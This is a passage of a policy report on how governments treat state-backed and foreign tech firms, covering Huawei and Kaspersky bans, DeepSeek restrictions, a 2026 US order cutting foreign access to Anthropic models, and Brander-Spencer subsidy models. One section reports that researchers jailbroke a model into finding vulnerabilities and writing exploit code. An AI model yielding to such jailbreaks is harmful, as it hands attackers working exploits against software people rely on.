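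Governments can also threaten state-financed firms without waiting for a subsidy case. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative, angry about EU regulation of American technology companies, threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named nine possible targets, including Mistral. Mistral was listed because it was European and well known, not because of Bpifrance's shares in the company or French computing subsidies.

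## Exclusion of foreign firms on security grounds

Subsidy law would barely apply to a donated stake in a lab, so a foreign official who distrusted the lab would probably turn to security law. A security agency can bar a company because of what the company's government might make it do, without having to prove injury.

### What officials have to show

When the United States banned Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, from federal systems, the company sued and the government had to defend its reasons. On September 13, 2017, the Department of Homeland Security used its powers under a law on the security of federal computers to order agencies to find Kaspersky products on their systems and, ninety days later, remove them. Congress soon replaced the order with a ban in the annual defence act, according to the trial court's ruling in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States*.

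The department pointed out that Kaspersky's software automatically sent data from customers' computers to servers in Russia or accessible from there. It also cited the company's ties to Russian intelligence and Russian laws that let intelligence services compel companies to help them. The law firm Venable (2018), which lists these grounds, concluded that the decision rested on suspicion. None of these grounds concerned Russian state funding, and Kaspersky was a private company.

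Kaspersky Lab (2018) argued in its complaint that department officials had admitted to Congress that they had no conclusive evidence that it had ever helped anyone breach a government system. It called the ban a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without trial, which the US Constitution forbids. The D.C. Circuit (2018), the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected the claim and held that the law was "prophylactic, not punitive" (quoted in SecurityWeek). Congress therefore needed good reason to see a risk but did not have to prove wrongdoing. The Internet Governance Project (2018), a university research group, objected that the government had relied on an expert's reading of Russian law when engineers could have examined what data actually crossed Russian networks.

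In June 2024 the US Commerce Department went further and banned Kaspersky from selling to anyone in the country.

The European Commission's January 2026 proposal for a new Cybersecurity Act would turn the same reasoning into a legal test. Hogan Lovells' *EU Cybersecurity Act 2.0 proposal* explains that the test covers "non-technical risk", the likelihood that a foreign government could influence a supplier in ways that disrupt services or expose data. Officials would consider whether a country's laws require companies to report software flaws to the authorities early, whether it has effective courts, and whether hackers operate from its territory (Inside Privacy's *European Commission Proposes Cybersecurity Act 2*). Under the draft, a government controls a supplier if it can exercise "decisive influence" over it. A subsidy is neither necessary nor sufficient for that influence.

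### Huawei and ZTE in mobile networks

A former engineer in the Chinese army founded Huawei, the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment, in 1987 (Mulligan and Linebaugh, *Huawei and U.S. Law*, 2021). In 2012 the US House intelligence committee warned that Huawei and its smaller Chinese rival ZTE threatened American networks. Small rural carriers kept buying from both because the equipment was cheap and worked.

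In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, barred carriers from spending federal telephone and internet subsidies on companies it had designated as security risks. The Fifth Circuit (2021), a federal appeals court, upheld the rule. In November 2022 the FCC also stopped approving new Huawei and ZTE equipment for sale. Congress has had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" what carriers had already installed.

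Other governments acted at different speeds, and many did not act at all.

| Country | Decision on Huawei | Scope or deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | August 2018 | Full ban from 5G |
| Japan | December 2018 | Ban from official contracts |
| Britain | July 2020 | Removal from 5G by the end of 2027 |
| France | July 2020 | No renewal of operators' licences after 2028 |
| Sweden | October 2020 | Removal from 5G by 2025 |
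| Canada | May 2022 | Ban from 5G, and removal from 4G by the end of 2027 |
| Germany | July 2024 | Removal from the core of 5G by the end of 2026, and of some management software by 2029 |
| Hungary, Switzerland, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | Allowed it | Use in 5G without apparent restrictions in 2021 |

The German agreement looks largely symbolic to Rühlig (2025), who attributes it to divided ministries and reluctance to reduce reliance on Chinese technology.

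Britain banned Huawei from its 5G networks because of American policy. In January 2020 it had decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of those networks, after British engineers had inspected the company's products for years. In May the United States cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. British security officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for the security of whatever parts Huawei used instead, and in July the government ordered operators to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks. It expected this to cost up to £2 billion and to delay 5G by two or three years.

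The EU has been debating a common rule all year. The January proposal would have given mobile operators at most 36 months to remove equipment from high-risk suppliers. The suppliers it could affect provide about 32% of the EU's 5G radio equipment. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) estimates the cost to operators at €3.4 to 4.3 billion a year for three years, or €10 to 13 billion in total. By September, the European Parliament wanted to cut the deadline to two years and Spain wanted to extend it to four (El Español's *El Parlamento Europeo reduce a dos años el plazo* (2026)). The chief executives of 17 operators warned that removal would use up the money for new networks.

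In early December 2026, EU governments dropped the part of a plan that would have let the Commission designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks. They feared economic retaliation from China, according to *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026), which relays reporting by Politico. The EU would keep the power to ban equipment from individual companies.

### DeepSeek and the House chairs' report

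DeepSeek's R1 model became famous in January 2025, and the first restrictions followed within weeks. On January 30, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek from government devices over the next few days. South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads of the app in February and allowed them again in April, after the company changed its practices. The Czech government banned DeepSeek from public administration in July. In the United States, the Navy, NASA, the Commerce Department and Texas, among others, told staff not to use it, but the federal government did not ban it nationally.

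Officials objected mainly to DeepSeek storing users' data in China, where the state could demand it. A House committee's April 2025 report called the website and app a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering" on Americans, as quoted by CyberScoop. DeepSeek's funding played little part in the bans. High-Flyer, a private Chinese hedge fund, was funding the company when these governments acted.

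The data objection is much weaker for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and run the model on their own machines. A company that runs DeepSeek's model on a server in Ohio sends no data to China. Microsoft offered DeepSeek's R1 model to its cloud customers within days of its release, while forbidding its own employees to use the DeepSeek app.

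On November 20, 2026, two US House committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, tried to extend the case for exclusion to Chinese open-weight models in a report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. They had spent seven months investigating why American companies use these models, and their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb's customer-service assistant, which handles about 80,000 conversations a day, runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers (Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026)).

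The chairs compare US companies' use of Chinese AI models with the use of Huawei equipment, and think the models would be harder to remove. A network operator can find a radio on a tower, but developers can rename a downloaded model, adapt it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The chairs also argue that a model brings its makers' priorities into every company that uses it. Their evidence of direct harm is weaker. They did not accuse the three companies of breaking the law, and Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid a Chinese developer. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairs recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

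The chairs argue that subsidy helps the danger spread. State funds, state-owned shareholders and cheap computing let Chinese labs sustain heavy losses and charge prices that American developers struggle to match, so American companies adopt the models and come to depend on them. The proposed ban would still cover every Chinese model, subsidised or not. The chairs also want an American open-weight initiative, and they have urged Trump to back low-cost American models (The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*). Here, foreign competition and the wish to exclude it have led to a demand for state backing at home. Similarly, Beijing's support helped Huawei survive American export controls, according to ITIF's *Backfire* (2025). The same controls cost American suppliers more than $33 billion in sales between 2021 and 2024.

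### China's exclusions of American technology

China excludes American technology for much the same reasons. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls its restrictions on American chips and computers a "mirror-image campaign". In May 2023 Chinese regulators barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from Micron, an American memory maker, after a security review whose findings they did not publish in detail. Micron estimated that the ban put a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue at risk. In July 2025 regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a hidden means of tracking or disabling it. They cited calls in the US Congress for chips that report their location, so the concern was again what a government might compel a company to do.

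Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer generative AI to the Chinese public. Regulators have registered hundreds of services, but not ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. American companies have also restricted access themselves. OpenAI blocked access to its models from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world.

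Some Chinese exclusions have little to do with rivalry, because Beijing wants domestic suppliers in its infrastructure regardless of who the foreign suppliers are. ECFR's *Secure and controllable* describes a state-owned utility that sought bids in June 2025 to replace the controllers of 67 working wind turbines in Hebei because the controllers came from Europe.

Chinese guidance on AI chips has also provided a small test of whether an American government stake affects how China treats a company. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. The guidance applied equally to Intel, nearly 10% of which Washington had owned for about ten weeks, and to Nvidia and AMD, in which it had no stake.

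### State-owned firms that governments let in

The United States has mostly treated Chinese state-owned companies no worse than private Chinese ones, and it has let in several state-owned companies from friendly countries.

| Company | State ownership | What the United States did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei | None, since the company says that its employees own it | Banned federal purchases (2018) and new equipment approvals (2022) |
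| ZTE | State-owned groups hold much of its main shareholder | The same |
| Dahua (cameras) | Little, since its founder was the largest shareholder | The same, with limits to the 2022 ban for some uses |
| Hikvision (cameras) | A state-owned electronics group is its main shareholder | The same as for Dahua |
| Deutsche Telekom | The German state owned more than 40% in 2001 and now owns about 28% | Let it buy a mobile network, with conditions |
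| ST Telemedia | Singapore's state investment company owns it | Let it buy a cable network, with conditions |
| Nokia | The Finnish state owns more than 5% | Let carriers replace Huawei equipment with Nokia's |

The FCC put Hikvision and Dahua on its list of security threats in March 2021 because Congress had already named both, as the D.C. Circuit recounted when they sued. Private ownership does not reassure American officials, who believe Beijing can direct any Chinese company. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2020) reached a similar view of Huawei in a detailed study, concluding that its owners are private but do not have complete control.

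The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, can review a foreign company's purchase of an American one. If the deal would give a foreign government control of the business, the committee must normally follow its 45-day review with an investigation of up to 45 days, unless senior officials decide that the deal would not harm national security. In sensitive sectors, a buyer must notify the committee if a foreign government owns at least 49% of the buyer and the deal would give the buyer at least 25% of the votes in the American company. The president can block a deal, but the committee more often negotiates conditions.

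A government can admit a foreign firm on security conditions and punish it later for breaking them, as the United States did after Deutsche Telekom bought VoiceStream, now T-Mobile US. Some senators opposed the purchase in 2000 because the German government was Deutsche Telekom's largest shareholder. The FCC approved it in April 2001, after the company had agreed with the Justice Department and the FBI to keep its American network under American control and to carry out wiretap orders. T-Mobile signed a new security agreement when it merged with Sprint. In 2024 CFIUS announced that it had fined T-Mobile $60 million for failing to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and for reporting some of the incidents late.

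The 2002 bid for Global Crossing is the closest thing to a test of whether security reviewers object more to state ownership or to ties with a rival government. ST Telemedia, a Singaporean state company, and Hutchison Whampoa, a private Hong Kong conglomerate, agreed to buy control of Global Crossing, whose undersea cables carried American government traffic. CFIUS worried about Hutchison's ties to Beijing, and Hutchison withdrew in April 2003. ST Telemedia took over the whole bid and won approval that September, with security conditions. Similarly, when a 2024 law forced ByteDance, a private company, to reduce its share of TikTok's American business to below 20%, Abu Dhabi's state fund MGX was among the buyers.

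In 2006 DP World, owned by the government of Dubai, acquired the leases of several American port terminals, and CFIUS cleared the deal. Congress objected, a House committee voted 62–2 to block it, and DP World sold the terminals. Critics complained about government ownership, but state-owned shipping companies from Singapore and China were already running terminals in American ports without a comparable uproar. Fear of an Arab owner after the attacks of September 11, 2001 probably mattered more.

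### Alliance, dependence or subsidy

Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen (2023), in *The US Way or Huawei*, rated 70 states' policies on Huawei as of October 2021. They placed 18 in the most open category, 23 in each of the two middle ones and six in the category of full bans. In a regression that included a country's size, its military ties to the United States and its trade, military ties were the best predictor of how strict its policy was.

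| Country's tie to the United States | Chance of unrestricted use of Huawei | Chance of a full ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewest American troops | 44% | 2% |
| Most American troops | 5% | 25% |
| No American arms imports | 31% | 4% |
| Highest share of American arms imports | 8% | 18% |
| Not an American ally or partner | 41% | 2% |
| American ally or partner | 20% | 6% |

Trade mattered much less. Countries that bought a larger share of their imports from China were somewhat more open to Huawei, but trade with the United States and distance from Beijing made no difference. In a 2024 master's thesis at the University of Chicago, Weijia Li also found that arms transfers were pivotal.

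The numbers are stronger evidence of association than of cause. The United States stations troops where governments already feel threatened, and those governments might have distrusted Huawei without any American pressure. There was heavy pressure, though, including a warning from US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo that countries using Huawei could lose intelligence sharing. The ratings also combine government bans with private operators' choices, so Norway and Portugal count as restrictive although neither government had banned the company.

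Some US allies did not exclude Huawei. Kuwait and Qatar host large American bases and chose it for their 5G networks. South Korea hosts more than 25,000 American troops and left the choice to its phone companies, one of which used Huawei. Japan banned the company. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Decoupling Chinese Technology and US Alliance Management* attributes the difference between Japan and South Korea partly to an alliance network that Washington built to deal with military threats.

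Christie and colleagues did not test whether subsidy affects bans, and could not have done so by studying a single company. Huawei had the same Chinese state support in both Sweden and Indonesia, so that support cannot explain why Sweden banned it and Indonesia did not. Subsidy may still have helped Huawei charge low prices, which made it attractive in both countries. The pairs of Chinese companies that the United States treated alike are better evidence that officials do not react to ownership.

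### A lab partly owned by Washington

The record suggests that most American allies would not exclude OpenAI on security grounds just because the US government owned 5% of it. A 5% stake on the same terms as the government's stake in Intel would fall far short of "decisive influence" in the EU's draft. A veto over important decisions, like the one the government has through its golden share in U.S. Steel, could come much closer to that threshold.

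American law already gives the US government power over every American lab, whoever owns it. The 2018 CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach American authorities without French agreement, although the US government owned no part of Microsoft. The June 2026 order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models did not depend on government ownership either. European officials who worry about compulsion should therefore worry equally about OpenAI and Anthropic, whether or not the US government holds a stake in either company.

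A government stake in a lab would matter more if Europe judged companies one by one, because officials would be more likely to look at each company's owners than under a rule that treats all of a country's companies alike. The EU moved toward company-by-company designation in December 2026 to avoid offending China, which could unintentionally make a lab with a government shareholder look riskier than its American rivals. Any restriction would probably begin in defence, policing and health systems, where buyers can already set security conditions.

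India is not a treaty ally of the United States, and its own disputes have shaped which foreign firms it excludes. It banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps in June 2020, two weeks after a border clash killed 20 Indian soldiers, and then began to phase out Huawei. In January 2025 its finance ministry told staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices because of the risk to confidential documents. The order applied equally to an American and a Chinese lab, neither of them state-owned. India did not shut out American labs after the United States imposed a 50% tariff on Indian goods in August 2025, and OpenAI announced its first Indian office that month. An American government stake in a lab would give Indian ministries another reason to keep sensitive work on domestic systems, but probably not a reason to block consumer use.

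Gulf governments have the least reason to object to state stakes in AI companies, since they own telecom operators and AI developers and hold shares in American labs. They care more about supply. G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, said in late 2023 that it was phasing out Chinese hardware to keep its access to American chips. Years of American warnings about Huawei had not had that effect, and the emirate's state-owned operator had chosen Huawei for 5G. An American government stake in a lab might even reassure Gulf buyers if it gave Washington a financial interest in keeping foreign customers connected.

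There is a strong case that dependence would keep everyone buying foreign AI in the short run. American carriers bought from Huawei for years after Congress warned them, European governments weakened their own cybersecurity proposal under the threat of retaliation, and American companies are adopting Chinese models today because they are cheap and good. Buyers of the best AI models have fewer alternatives than buyers of network equipment did. Ericsson and Nokia could replace Huawei at extra cost, but a German company that gave up OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have to choose between Mistral, whose models are weaker, and Chinese models, which raise the same security concerns more acutely.

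Models are also easier to replace than radio towers, which weakens the argument over time. A company that rents a model over the internet can often switch in weeks, and even the House chairs estimate that removing an embedded model would take months, compared with years for Huawei's equipment. Dependence would protect a lab with a government shareholder while its models were clearly better, but much less once a European or open-weight rival caught up.

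## Governments that control access to their labs' models, and the rival labs this prompts

A country can also lose a foreign AI model it wants to keep if the supplier's government cuts off the supply. The United States has done this with advanced chips since 2022. In June 2026 it did so with AI models for the first time, and within days European politicians were calling for models that Washington could not cut off.

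### The order of June 12

Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, especially against hacking. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organizations use Anthropic's models to find flaws in important software. Three days later, late on a Friday afternoon, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

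Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it responded to the US order blocking foreign access by switching off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, described the order as the first export control to target specific AI models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies to look for internal tools and sales software that passed requests to the two models automatically, since a foreign employee might be using them without knowing it.

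The legal basis was weak. The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in a short list of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, yet restricted nearly all foreigners. The department also cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, did not have to approve such a letter, according to S&P Global (2026).

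It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But people who use Fable send questions and receive answers without seeing the model's weights or code. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to technology is not a release of it. The government could reply that foreign labs can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. The Harvard essay rejects this argument. Engineers can also, with great effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as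 a deemed export.

A legal technology company sued on June 23, and the government withdrew the order a week later. The weakness of the legal case offered foreign users little reassurance, because both models became unavailable long before any judge could rule.

Anthropic objected mainly to the facts and the procedure. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and transparent rules. The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and its main cloud provider, had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that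 weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit.

Anthropic was judging its own product, but outsiders agreed with its assessment. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risk beyond those that other public models already pose. Kessler told Congress that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, but the department has not published that evaluation.

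*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 he lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also refuses more harmless coding requests.

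Lutnick also set conditions. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the US government, and cooperate with it on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls. Anthropic separately promised the government earlier access to its strongest models, computing power for official tests, and staff to work beside the testers. These commitments tied Anthropic more closely to the US government as foreign customers regained access to Fable.

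### Who approves the customers

OpenAI faced similar pressure without a formal order. On June 26 it announced that it would at first release its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to a small group of partners approved by the Trump administration, about 20 according to WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The administration agreed to a broad launch about two weeks later.

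On July 17, CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the White House would begin approving the lists of organizations allowed to use the labs' most powerful models (summarized in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). The lists were Anthropic's for Project Glasswing and OpenAI's for Daybreak, its equivalent programme. Approval would come through Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not approve releases and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies" (Quartz (2026)).

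The denial is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's June letter, which had a list of approved organizations attached that he reserved the right to change "at any time", as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Kessler was more candid when a congressman asked how the government could compel the next lab to cooperate with a voluntary scheme. He answered that companies now know the government has tools to limit the spread of their models. President Trump's executive order of June 2 had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing of new models, but Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that licensing followed anyway. The think tank is a Democratic-leaning critic of the administration, but the sequence of events largely supports its argument.

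In early August the administration finished a framework for reviewing models up to 30 days before release, but decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials had not made clear whether any foreign government could be a "trusted partner" with early access. This matters more to allies than the details of the testing, and even a published rule excluding them would remove the uncertainty.

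Washington's own export policy conflicts with restricting access to American models. In July 2025 Trump set up a programme to sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and software, with faster export licences for the chosen companies. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) pointed out that buyers now have to ask whether the models in these packages will keep running.

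Allied governments mostly asked to be included. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted strategic partners to help design the controls "rather than having something that gets imposed". The European Union signed up to Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on supply chains for AI, while it was negotiating for access to Mythos. A.J. Bhadelia said governments were concluding that they would "build around" what they couldn't work with (quoted in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026)). He handles government affairs for Cohere, a Canadian AI developer that would benefit if governments did so.

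### Europe's wait for Mythos

European anger about access began before the June order. Anthropic revealed the first Mythos model in April and shared it with a few dozen organizations, nearly all American. The model had found flaws in software that European banks and governments use daily, but no European institution could see the findings. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several governments demanded access, according to The Next Web. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups asked the Commission to get access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

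Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access around the end of May. The European Commission did not confirm until September 10 that the agency had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* describes months of haggling over what ENISA could see and do. ENISA may use the model only for defence and did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1. According to an insider, the British AI Security Institute did not receive Mythos 5.1 either.

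It is unclear how much of the delay the US government caused. The export order was in force for 18 of the roughly 100 days, but Mythos 5, unlike Fable, stayed limited to approved American organizations after June 30 while Anthropic and the government discussed which foreign partners to add. Company policy seems to have mattered too, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and ENISA had it within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The EU was also in a stronger bargaining position by then, because on August 2 the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on the most powerful models and to demand access to them.

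### What Europe did after the order

European politicians responded within days of the June 12 order. Some lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch". Austria proposed that the EU host Anthropic, and France and Germany called for sovereign AI, meaning models and computing capacity that Europe controls.

The Austrian idea would have been difficult to carry out. Commerce's letter required a licence to export the models themselves, so Anthropic could not legally have moved Fable to Vienna while the order stood. American export rules also apply to American technology after it leaves the country. A European Anthropic would have had to train new models in Europe, with enough computing power and staff willing to move there. The proposal is more useful as a sign of what a close US partner was willing to say in public.

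Much of what European governments later announced was already under way. The table separates the plans by when they began.

| Plan | When it began | Link to the June order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Gigafactories", very large public-private computing centres for AI | The Commission proposed the €20 billion fund in February 2025 and opened a call for seven sites on July 30, 2026 | None at the start |
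| Joint industrial AI project of 19 EU countries, worth over €10 billion | Governments were preparing it in 2025 and launched it in September 2026 | None at the start |
| EU access to Mythos | Europeans demanded it in April and May 2026 | The order probably delayed it |
| French and German push for sovereign AI | The two countries held a summit on digital sovereignty in November 2025 | The order gave it urgency |
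| Austrian offer to host Anthropic | June 2026 | Direct response |
| European Future AI Lab | Announced on December 2, 2026 | Partial at most |

The EU opened its call for gigafactories only seven weeks after the June order (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies*, 2026), too little time to design such a programme from scratch. The industrial project described in *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) uses an EU procedure that lets governments jointly subsidize a project, and such projects take years to prepare. The order may have made both easier to defend in budget debates, but it did not create them.

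The European Future AI Lab is more plausibly a response to the order. Seven countries, including France, launched it in Paris with the Commission's support. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), a statement from the French president's office, presents it as a boost to European research in sovereign AI. Its stated purpose is to reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) describes a non-profit that will receive public computing time and €800 million from private partners over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and expects work to start in the second quarter of 2027. However, the Commission had already announced a frontier AI initiative in October 2025, so Europe would probably have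 created something similar without the order, perhaps later or with less money.

The lab is also less of a rival to OpenAI than its purpose suggests. *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), from Le Fil IA's automated news service, reports that it will study new designs, such as models of the physical world, with 100 million hours of computing on AI chips a year, or about 11,400 chips running continuously. Elon Musk's xAI had 100,000 in a single building in 2024. The lab is much further than Mistral from being a state-backed champion in the strict sense, because it is a non-profit that publishes its research and has no product to compete with foreign firms.

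### Whether Europe should compete at the frontier

Those who want Europe to build its own leading models argue mostly that it depends on foreign suppliers who can cut off access. In the spring of 2026, Europeans had to ask an American company for permission to learn about security flaws in their own banks' software, and in June the American government showed that it could withdraw such permission in an afternoon. People who have trained advanced models are also better at testing other people's, so Europe may find it hard to regulate frontier labs without having one of its own. Supporters add that time is short. An EU envoy quoted in Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) gave that estimate, which is not much longer than the lab will need to hire its staff and begin work.

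Opponents doubt that Europe is willing to spend enough to catch up. The lab's first billion euros is roughly one four-hundredth of what OpenAI and its partners plan to spend on Stargate. Europe would also have to train its models on American-designed chips, mostly Nvidia's, and the US government controls their export. The lab would therefore depend on the United States for hardware, though less than if it rented American models, because chips already installed in Germany would keep working after an export ban and rented models would not.

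One cheaper way for companies to limit the damage from a cut-off is to run open-weight models, including Mistral's and the Chinese ones, on their own machines, where nobody else can switch them off. These models trail the best, which hardly matters for customer service but may matter a great deal for finding software flaws before an attacker does.

Another objection is that there is more money in using AI than in building it. Former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi, in his 2024 report on European competitiveness, said it was too late to build challengers to the big American cloud companies and stressed the use of AI in European industry. Governments seem to agree with him in practice, since the industrial project is about ten times the size of the new lab. Others would rather rely on the law. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), published by the Brussels think tank CEPS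 five days after the order, addresses the AI "that Europe isn't building".

Europe has a weak commercial case for trying to overtake OpenAI with a billion euros, but a stronger case for keeping a team that could train a good model if foreign governments cut off access to their labs' models. The lab as announced looks closer to the second aim, though it is also betting on new designs that might matter.

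### How one champion can breed another

*Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (1985), by James Brander and Barbara Spencer, gives economists' standard explanation of why governments subsidize companies in markets with room for only a few. In its model, two countries each have one firm, and both firms sell only to a third country. Because they have few competitors, the firms earn more than they need to stay in business. If one government commits to a subsidy before the firms decide how much to produce, its firm can credibly expand, and the foreign firm cuts back. The extra profit that shifts to the subsidizing country can exceed the cost of the subsidy.

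Paul Krugman (1987) put the argument into a simple table in *Is Free Trade Passé?*, naming his two firms Boeing and Airbus. Each must decide whether to build a new airliner. The numbers are invented profits in arbitrary units, including any subsidy.

| Who builds the airliner | No subsidy | Europe pays Airbus 10 to build | Both governments pay 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | Boeing −5, Airbus −5 | Boeing −5, Airbus 5 | Boeing 5, Airbus 5 |
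| Only Boeing | Boeing 100, Airbus 0 | Boeing 100, Airbus 0 | Boeing 110, Airbus 0 |
| Only Airbus | Boeing 0, Airbus 100 | Boeing 0, Airbus 110 | Boeing 0, Airbus 110 |
| Neither | 0 for each | 0 for each | 0 for each |

Without subsidies, the market can support only one firm. If Boeing has a head start, Airbus expects to lose 5 by entering, so it stays out and Boeing earns 100.

Now suppose Europe promises Airbus 10 if it builds. Airbus then earns 5 if Boeing builds and 110 if it does not, so it profits either way. Boeing knows Airbus will build, expects to lose 5 if it builds too, and withdraws. Airbus earns 110, of which European taxpayers paid 10, so Europe is 100 better off and the United States is 100 worse off.

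If Washington then also pays 10, both firms build and each earns 5, but each country loses 5 overall once the subsidy is counted. The United States would have gained 100 if neither government had paid anything.

With Krugman's numbers, Europe loses 5 if it matches a subsidy that Washington is certain to keep paying, and nothing if it stays out. Matching makes sense only if Europe expects Washington to give up first or values having its own supplier at more than 5. The June order raised what a European government might pay for a model that no American official can switch off, though it did not change the profits in the table.

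In the fuller Brander and Spencer model, firms choose how much to produce as well as whether to enter, which also gives governments a commercial reason to match a rival's subsidy. Suppose each unit costs 40 to make and sells for 100 minus the two firms' total output. The table gives each country's gain, which is its firm's profit minus the cost of the subsidy.

| Subsidy per unit | Country A's gain | Country B's gain | Price to buyers |
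| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 400 | 400 | 60 |
| A pays 15, B pays nothing | 450 | 225 | 55 |
| Both pay 12 | 288 | 288 | 52 |

Once A has subsidized, B can recover a little of its loss by doing the same. If A pays 15, for example, B's best reply is a subsidy of 11.25, which raises its gain from 225 to about 253. When each government chooses its best reply to the other, each ends up with 288, well below the 400 it would have had without subsidies. Only buyers in the third country gain, because they pay 52 instead of 60. Most countries are in the third country's position with AI.

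In the same table, an access order has the effect of a subsidy to the foreign rival. If Washington bars Boeing from selling abroad, Airbus can earn up to 100 without any subsidy from Europe. Even the risk of such a ban helps Airbus. If Airbus would lose 5 if Boeing stays and earn 100 if Boeing leaves, it should enter once it thinks the chance of Boeing leaving is above about 5%. An 18-day interruption is far less serious than a permanent departure, but it gives the customers who lived through it a reason to keep a second supplier. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, made a similar point about China in July, when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat the best American models on at least one benchmark. He wrote that other countries "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down".

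### How often governments match each other

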